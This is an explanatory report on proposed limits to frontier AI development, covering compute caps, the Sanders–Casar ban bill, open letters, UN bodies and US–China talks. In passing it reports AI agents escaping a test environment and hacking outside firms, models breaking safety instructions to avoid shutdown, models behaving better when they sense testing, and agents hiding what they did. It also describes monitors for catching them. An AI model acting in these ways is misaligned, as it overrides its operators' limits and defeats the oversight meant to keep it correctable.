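# Government and international limits on advanced AI development: do they protect humanity or delay progress?

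## What does it mean to limit AI development?

Limits on AI development are laws, treaties or company commitments that restrict which AI systems developers may build, how large those systems may be, or how soon one generation may follow another. Most other AI regulation concerns how people use existing systems, for example to screen job applicants or generate fake images. Supporters say limits protect humanity from machines that nobody can control. Opponents say they suppress a technology that could cure diseases and make most people richer.

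In September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". A day later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, published by Common Dreams, quotes Casar as saying experts were warning that such AI "could kill countless numbers of people". Supporters and opponents of limits often have different things in mind. A "limit" can be anything from a duty to publish a safety report to a prison sentence for building a prohibited system, and the arguments for and against change with the meaning.

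### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The first stage of building one is pre-training, in which the developer feeds an enormous collection of text, code and images into a neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a frontier model has billions or trillions of them. At each step, the network predicts the next fragment of the data, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This process runs on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

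The total number of arithmetic operations in this work is the training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard network a rule of thumb gives the figure:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of text fragments, or tokens, in the training data. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters. A network with 500 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about a month to complete them. Lawmakers like this number because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Sanders–Casar bill would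 pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Pre-training produces a model that continues text well but follows instructions badly. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Next, the company's own staff use the model, sometimes long before customers can, partly to write code and run experiments for its successor. The last stage is public release. The company may offer the model through an app or a paid API, which it can shut off later, or it may publish the model's parameters, which it cannot take back.

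A limit can act at each of these points, or before the first. Landes notes that in the November 2026 midterms American communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures and passed about 33 restrictive ones, though voters complained mostly about electricity bills and noise. Training can also stop midway. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had to pause training its models after its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked other firms, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). For internal use, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes safeguards including tools to catch a company's own AI agents misusing its computing power. At release, the Sanders–Casar bill would require federal approval before a company deploys an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles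 Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### From disclosure to ban

Disclosure requirements are the mildest limit. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit requirements for work in which AI systems help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A disclosure rule doesn't stop development by itself, but it gives regulators the facts they would need to do so later.

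Requiring tests for dangerous abilities before a model is released goes further. Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits the companies to monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during both training and deployment, and to have an outside evaluator check that the monitoring works. The commitments are voluntary, though the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that regulators could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

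One kind of limit requires a developer to get outside approval before it spends money on training a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quotes OpenAI's earlier statement that it may become important "to get independent review before starting to train future systems". Under a licensing rule, the developer could not start training until the reviewer gave permission.

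A pause halts training or release until a set date or until a condition is met. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, makes the condition a working federal regulator with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A cap lets training continue under a ceiling. The bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would act as a cap during the pause, because developers could still train anything smaller. In a passage on independent review, OpenAI floated a gentler version in which the most advanced developers might agree to limit how fast their training compute grows. A ban has no end date. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and changing that would require another act of Congress.

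Approval before training, a pause on training, a cap and a ban all restrict development. Disclosure requirements leave a company free to build and sell models. Required testing or approval before release restricts only use by outsiders, so the company can still finish a model and run it internally, even if it is never released. This leaves a large gap if a new model's most valuable use is helping to build the next one. A limit on development need not affect existing products. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the pause proposed in the letter would not affect the use of systems already on the market.

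### Superintelligence and "super intelligence"

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean an AI system that exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks, but the definitions in proposals differ significantly. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar set a much lower bar in their summary, which includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could argue that models on sale today already meet that description. Their alternative test covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

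US government texts of late 2026 use "superintelligence" in a broader sense. On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" or "SI". For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, as Arnold & Porter explain, so an agency could apply it to a spam filter. The accord itself covers frontier models in general. When Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", he was apparently talking about AI as a whole. His science adviser had until late November to draft a new statutory definition, which only Congress can adopt.

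Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors. In its full form, no human takes part, and each generation might arrive sooner than the last. In the partial form already under way, people direct the research and AI does a growing share of it. Casar has named recursive self-improvement as a target of his bill.

### The open letters of 2023, 2025 and 2026

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If companies could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts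 would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter drew 31,810 signatures, but the pause did not happen.

Elon Musk, who signed it, now runs his own AI company. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has since said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has said he favours trying to slow down if other countries do, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

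In October 2025 the institute changed its demand. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Five Nobel laureates signed, along with religious leaders and political figures of the left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The institute's websites give different signature totals, 71,390 and 134,015. A month earlier, the Global Call for AI Red Lines had asked governments to agree on specific things that AI must never do.

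It is unclear what companies would have to stop doing today under the 2025 statement, because the prohibition applies to an end product that does not yet exist. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a commentary by a supporter, interprets it as covering only actions with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. Much current work could continue under that interpretation, at least until someone had to decide which training run carried that risk. Eleven months later, the Sanders–Casar bill put a prohibition into legislative language without the statement's conditions for lifting it. Both the House and Senate versions were still in committee in November 2026.

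On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published the third letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and their number had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about the letter a few days later. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask for a pause, according to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

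This is a far smaller request than the one made in 2023, and some of the people making it had the power to slow their own companies. They explained that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In an early September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws in turn urged the laboratories to coordinate a slower pace among themselves. Amodei and OpenAI then made their own pacing proposals.

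### How fast AI is improving

The employees worried that AI would speed up its own development. The best-known measure of this comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

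Doubling at that rate means a tenfold increase in a year. Six months, the length of the pause that the 2023 signatories wanted, is now long enough for a threefold increase, and a bill that took a year to pass would apply to models quite unlike the ones its drafters knew.

The trend holds best for tasks whose results software can check, mainly coding and mathematics, which also suit reinforcement learning. Models did much worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a research direction is closer to these judgment tasks, so a long time horizon does not by itself mean that a model could run a laboratory.

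From August to October 2026, METR researchers examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) sets out METR's serious reservations. The benchmark index may exaggerate real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

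The estimate depends heavily on models that Anthropic had not released. As thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. If METR is right, the acceleration appeared during internal use, which a rule about public release does not cover.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use by their own staff to argue that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and that the tasks AI can manage there are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. The fast progress on benchmarks and the slower progress on real work could both be real, since a model can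 improve quickly on checkable problems and still be held back by the rest of a researcher's job. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the one laboratory where METR measured a doubling of the pace, because the company has not released comparably detailed figures, so outsiders cannot yet make the same comparison there.

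## What has the United Nations proposed?

No United Nations body has decided to slow, cap or ban AI development. Since 2024 the General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, has adopted resolutions on AI cooperation and created a scientific panel and an annual conference. The calls for firmer action have come from individual officials, groups of governments and the heads of AI companies. News reports often credit all of this to "the UN", though a letter from one official carries far less weight than an Assembly vote, which is itself usually not binding.

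### What the UN can require of states

The UN's founding treaty, the Charter, allows the General Assembly to discuss almost any subject and make recommendations. States are free to ignore these recommendations, except on the UN's own affairs, such as its budget. If the Assembly voted for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, no government would have to enforce it. A large majority in favour would still show what most governments could accept, and the Assembly sometimes uses a resolution to open treaty negotiations.

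Treaties create legal duties, but only for the states that join. If a government finds the terms too strict, it can stay out, and AI companies could then move their training to that country. Treaties also commonly take years to negotiate and more years to ratify, and developers release several generations of models in that time.

The Security Council can impose duties on every member state, including those that object, because all members agreed to carry out its decisions when they joined the UN. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council must first determine that something threatens international peace before it can order measures in response. Such a decision needs votes from nine of the Council's fifteen members, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it.

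The Council normally directs these orders at a particular country or armed group, but in April 2004 it passed a general rule, Resolution 1540. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had confessed less than three months earlier to passing nuclear technology abroad. The resolution requires every state to ban non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, from developing, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control the materials that go into them. It bound states without their having to sign it. A resolution on the same model could require every government to stop companies on its territory from training certain AI systems.

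The precedent has weaknesses. No permanent member of the Security Council wanted to protect nuclear smugglers, but several want their own AI companies to succeed. Resolution 1540 also defines non-state actors as those acting without a state's lawful authority. If the Council copied that definition for AI, a government could exempt its laboratories by licensing them. The Council also created no inspectorate in 2004. Governments report to a committee on the laws they have passed, so the committee learns little about what happens inside individual facilities.

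The veto matters most because the United States and China can each use it to block any Council resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the Assembly's new scientific body, cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The Council therefore cannot force a cap on the two countries where it would have the most effect. If both had already agreed to a cap, however, the Council could extend it to all other countries, and companies could not avoid it by moving.

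### What the General Assembly has decided

The United States drafted the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which passed on 21 March 2024. It encourages governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to share its benefits with poorer countries. In its firmest passage, the Assembly asks states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. China led the second resolution, which passed on 1 July 2024 and focuses on helping developing countries acquire skills and infrastructure. Neither resolution restricts what a developer may build.

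In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on digital technology. Governments promised to cooperate more closely on AI and decided to set up an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The Compact is not a treaty and does not limit the training of AI models.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, also from September 2024, contains the same two ideas. It is the final report of an advisory body that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened the year before. Its members also considered an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one at that stage. The usual model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The members wrote that if the risks became more serious and more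 concentrated, governments might need to consider a stronger institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Such an institution could police a cap, but the condition for considering it is vague enough that governments could disagree for years about whether the risks meet it.

The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its records. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025) sets out their mandates. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel publishes an annual summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and can add shorter briefs when it considers them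 necessary.

The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members can write that nobody knows how to control a certain kind of system, but they cannot recommend that governments stop companies from building it. Climate scientists who advise governments follow a similar rule. The Assembly also excluded military AI from the work of both new bodies, so a pause based on the Panel's work alone would not cover armed forces, which may be among the most determined developers of advanced systems.

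The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and other groups together for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Assembly's list of subjects includes trustworthy systems, human oversight, gaps between rich and poor countries, and open-source models, but not the pace of development or the size of models. Two co-chairs write a summary at the end of each meeting, so governments do not have to agree on a common text.

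That could change slightly in 2027. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when states may also reconsider the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of both bodies, as saying that this review is the only point at which they could get "more teeth". He added that any member state can propose a new resolution at any time, as the United States and China did in 2024.

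### What the UN's scientists have found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. Nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own using tools, will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

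The Panel also explained why outsiders find it hard to judge how dangerous a model is. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and may behave better then than they would afterwards. Several leading developers hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them. A rule against training models beyond some dangerous ability would be hard to enforce for the same reason, because a regulator would first have to measure that ability reliably.

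The members called the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act now on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence that may come too late. Supporters of limits take this as a reason to act early, but weak evidence also makes it easy to choose a limit that sacrifices large benefits and prevents little harm. The Panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument in use, from binding laws to company ethics codes, and hardly any evidence about whether they work.

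The members also drew no firm conclusion about some dangers. They wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, but that the size of that risk is poorly understood. They described large benefits too, including an AI system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. At the launch, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and one of the two co-chairs, summed up the report for reporters. "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed," she said, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

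The co-chairs have gone further in their own statements than the members did together in the report. In a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Ressa warned that the risks to "our species" were too high on the present course. The report deserves more weight than the co-chairs' statements because it reflects a broad consensus, though no member had to endorse every sentence.

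The Panel's first brief followed on 21 September. It examined the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and the Panel's other co-chair, said that researchers had long expected loss of control to require a goal that the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. He said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three had now come together in a real system.

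The Panel drew two lessons from the incident. The more obvious one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, which companies can correct without slowing development. The second, which better cybersecurity will not fix, is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The Panel wrote that the usual model of safeguarding was "unravelling", and doubted whether today's safeguards would still work once agents could understand them and plan around them. It added that speed was only part of the problem. A pause would allow more time to find better ways of training and supervising agents, but somebody would still have to do that work.

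The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat their uncertainty as a sign that the systems would remain controllable. One incident cannot show how often such incidents will happen, but it carries more weight than the laboratory results because the agents attacked an outside company's working systems.

Critics have questioned the Panel's independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges close links between the Panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The claim rests on one outlet's investigation, and a link to a donor does not show which way the Panel's findings might be biased. The co-chairs' public record is easier to check. Bengio signed the 2023 pause letter, and Ressa presented the 2025 Red Lines appeal to the General Assembly. Governments that oppose limits can cite this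 history to question the Panel's independence, but it is not evidence about the other 38 members.

### What happened in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, it drew more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion of AI.

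According to CADE, the co-chairs' summary focuses on the gap between countries that have AI and countries that do not. Delegates wanted more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, along with protection for human rights and children. Many asked for help developing and shaping AI themselves, not just access to foreign products. The meeting produced no commitment to slow AI development.

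This result was predictable, because a government whose hospitals and schools have hardly any AI may see a proposal to restrict computing power as a proposal to keep its country behind. A cap on only the largest training runs would affect almost none of these countries' plans, since they have no laboratories working near that scale. Supporters of a cap would have to persuade them of this and probably offer something in return, most likely money. Guterres has proposed a global fund to build AI capacity in poorer countries, with a first target of about three billion dollars.

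### The call for red lines

In September 2025, as world leaders gathered at the UN, campaigners and scientists, including several Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with working enforcement. The appeal came from outside the UN, and the General Assembly did not vote on it.

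Whether red lines would limit development depends on where governments draw them. Some of the organisers' examples would ban uses of AI, such as control of nuclear weapons and mass surveillance, and a developer could obey these bans and keep training larger models. Other examples concern a model's abilities, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. To obey these, a developer might have to stop training before the model acquired the ability. These red lines would restrict development, but they are also harder to enforce, for the reasons the Panel gave about testing.

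Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. In late November 2026, with about five weeks left, Guterres was still asking them to begin discussions on a much weaker document. The closest they came during the year was signing political declarations. In September, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed one, led by Finland and Norway, that calls for binding international oversight of frontier models. The declaration only states their intent, and they would still need to negotiate the binding rules.

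### A fortnight of appeals in September 2026

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote to governments and frontier AI companies on 14 September, warning of "unprecedented risks" and calling on them to act urgently. The letter came from one official, though CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) presents it as a call by the UN as a whole. "Rein in" could mean slowing AI development or supervising its use more closely, and Türk's office has no power to impose either on companies or states.

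In his farewell address to world leaders on 22 September, Guterres used a more definite term, calling for the "responsible pacing" of AI (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). Pacing means that development continues only as fast as safety work and oversight can follow. It would be a real limit if enforced, and this was the closest he came to asking for one, but he proposed no mechanism for it. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the words but asked every country for much more, including licences before development begins and a halt to work on recursive self-improvement.

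The next day, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the Security Council at a meeting convened by France. Pandey (2026), in *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards*, reports that both men wanted countries to work through the Council on safeguards that would stop AI from becoming too powerful to control. Read literally, that would limit AI's capabilities, but Amodei's specific requests were milder. He asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to develop ways of verifying what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, misuse and loss of control.

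The first request is a red line, and part of it is already law. Resolution 1540 requires states to prohibit non-state actors from making biological weapons, whatever tools they use. A new rule would go further if it required developers to keep their models from being able to help make such weapons. The other requests would manage risk. Most limits also depend on verifying what models can do, so governments that wanted a cap later would lose nothing by starting with verification. The Council heard the two men at a briefing, which does not end in a vote, and the American representative rejected any new global governance structure. Because the United States has a veto, its objection is enough to stop a binding resolution for now.

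Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made the most developed suggestion on 26 September. "We must explore all options", he told the General Assembly, including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions, and leaves the detailed obligations to later agreements. The climate change convention that governments adopted in 1992, for example, contained no binding emissions targets for individual countries. The first such targets followed in the Kyoto Protocol five years later. Many countries join framework conventions because membership requires little of them at first, but the first treaty changes little for the same reason.

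Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that Balakrishnan said it was "too late to call for a halt" because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the huge financial incentives for companies that already have frontier models. These are reasons to expect that governments and companies will not agree to a halt, but they don't show that a halt is technically impossible or would do no good. They also make it harder to agree on the strict safeguards he prefers, because a company under pressure to release its next model has a motive to resist a demanding test as well as a pause.

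His own list contained both kinds of measure. To manage risk, he wanted rigorous testing before deployment, ways to intervene when systems misbehave, and an international institution to set common technical standards. For the institution, he cited the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. He also asked for "clear limits on what autonomous systems can do", which could become red lines if a later agreement spelled them out. Garekar notes that Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan made a similar call for a common international legal framework. Singapore's suggestion remains an idea to explore, and no government has yet opened negotiations on it.

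### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported that Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight". At the closing press conference that day he made a slightly weaker request, calling on states "to begin discussions" on such a framework, dpa-AFX reported.

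Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what he wants it to contain:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for every country to put these into practice

The list does not restrict how large or capable a model may become, and it omits "responsible pacing". Guterres told reporters that the aim was "not to stop innovation or spread fear". Independent evaluation could become a limit if a developer whose model failed had to withhold it or stop training. The list requires neither, so the framework as it stands would manage risk without limiting development.

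The summit was not meant to produce binding rules. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* explains that the organisers wanted common principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems. In his opening speech, Guterres spoke of comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, without "a one-size-fits-all model", according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). This flexibility makes it easier for governments to join, but it also lets those with weak rules claim that they already comply.

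Many countries could not carry out even this programme today. According to Mediafax, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six. The hosts' closing declaration contains no firm promises of money and names no donors for the proposed capacity fund. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* called the declaration a political appeal and found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to anything.

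Two leaders suggested ways for individual countries to put pressure on AI developers without waiting for a treaty. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants an off switch to be a condition of sale, so that her government could cut off an AI service in an emergency. She also said that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. An off switch would limit the use of AI in Barbados but not its development. President Emmanuel Macron of France argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a statement signed by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, before selling in a market. Countries that refused to buy from companies that ignore safety rules could influence what those companies build, if the countries were large enough customers. Barbados alone is too small, which is presumably why Mottley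 also wants common rules.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December and said he would advise his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI. The next Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027. Guterres's one-year target falls in November 2027, two months into the Assembly session at which governments can first revise the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that the recent warnings from AI companies had created political momentum but were unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run. He said the UN's supporters would have to convince the US government before the organisation could have a role beyond hosting discussions, which he called "an extremely uphill task".

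## What will the United States, China and other governments agree to?

A worldwide limit on AI development would need the consent of the United States and China. Neither has agreed to slow down, but in 2026 they agreed to discuss AI risks and warn each other about serious incidents. Britain and France want more countries to do the same and to let independent experts examine frontier models, but neither is asking for a cap or a ban.

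### The United States

President Trump objects to limits mainly because he thinks they could make the United States lose its lead over China. On 13 September he argued that winning the race would help deal with the risks, according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics. Nine days later he told the UN General Assembly that he would not stifle the technology.

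The White House Accord of 29 September shows that the president will accept voluntary commitments and outside audits at home. An auditor who found a serious fault could not force a company to stop training, and any penalty for breaking a commitment would probably come after the model had been built.

Trump's language on AI limits softened in November. In September he had posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 20 November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump announced that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

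His remarks to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit on 19 November are less clear, because reports differ on an important word. In Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026), an AFP report, he opposes any form of "globalist regulation". In Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, a Bloomberg report, the phrase is "robust regulation". The first version rules out international control but leaves room for strict American laws, while the second rules out both. Either way, he added that the United States would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, and a cap would do that to the largest models.

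Trump has in effect required that a new rule neither badly hurt the industry nor give China the lead. A pause would probably hurt the industry badly, since investors value the leading laboratories for the more capable models they expect them to build. But it need not give China the lead, because the United States would stay ahead if both countries stopped at the same moment and each could check on the other. A cap is riskier for Washington, because Chinese developers could keep training until they reached the same ceiling.

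Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has negotiated with Beijing on AI, makes a different case against slowing down. He told CNBC that AI attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. His argument has some merit, since a defender with weaker tools than the attacker is at a disadvantage. But his account of where attacks come from is wrong, or at least badly incomplete. OpenAI's own agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories then reported similar incidents, as AFP noted in its APEC report. Faster American development would not protect anyone from those agents and could produce more of them.

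American voters are more worried about AI than their president is. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) cites an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. About eight in ten wanted the government to treat human control of AI as an important priority. The survey does not show how many would support a cap once they knew its drawbacks.

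### China

Chinese officials speak more favourably about international rules than Trump does, but their public commitments concern control and misuse more than the pace of development. After Xi visited the White House in September, his government declared that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could jointly prevent its abuse, according to War on the Rocks (2026), a website on defence policy. A developer could comply with both statements and still train larger models every few months. China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary slowdown.

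Beijing also has reason to distrust a slowdown that American companies propose. In September a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. A post from a broadcaster's account carries less weight than a foreign ministry statement, but the suspicion behind it is reasonable, because a simultaneous pause would keep China in second place for as long as it lasted. A cap set above the best American models would be easier for Beijing to accept and harder for Washington, because it would leave China room to catch up.

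China's plan for international rules is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi proposed to APEC leaders in South Korea on 1 November 2025, at a meeting that Trump did not attend. The organisation would set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* (2026). Chinese officials have suggested basing it in Shanghai, and in June 2026 the state news agency Xinhua reported that Beijing was stepping up preparations to establish it.

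Sharing AI widely and slowing its development are different aims. Countries with little AI of their own would gain from access to Chinese models and expertise, which makes the proposal attractive to many of the governments that met in Geneva in July. An organisation that made its rules in Shanghai could also give China more influence over AI standards. The organisation would need inspectors to enforce a cap, and American laboratories would have to admit them. Trump's opposition to global regulation makes that very unlikely while he is in office.

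### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Before Xi's September visit, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. According to the American summary of the later Trump–Xi meeting, the presidents agreed to create a channel for communicating about such incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits. The summary gives November as the deadline for the next exchange.

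Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, in a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. Each government would use the channel to alert the other directly to serious incidents. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned his audience to have no illusions about the countries' differences.

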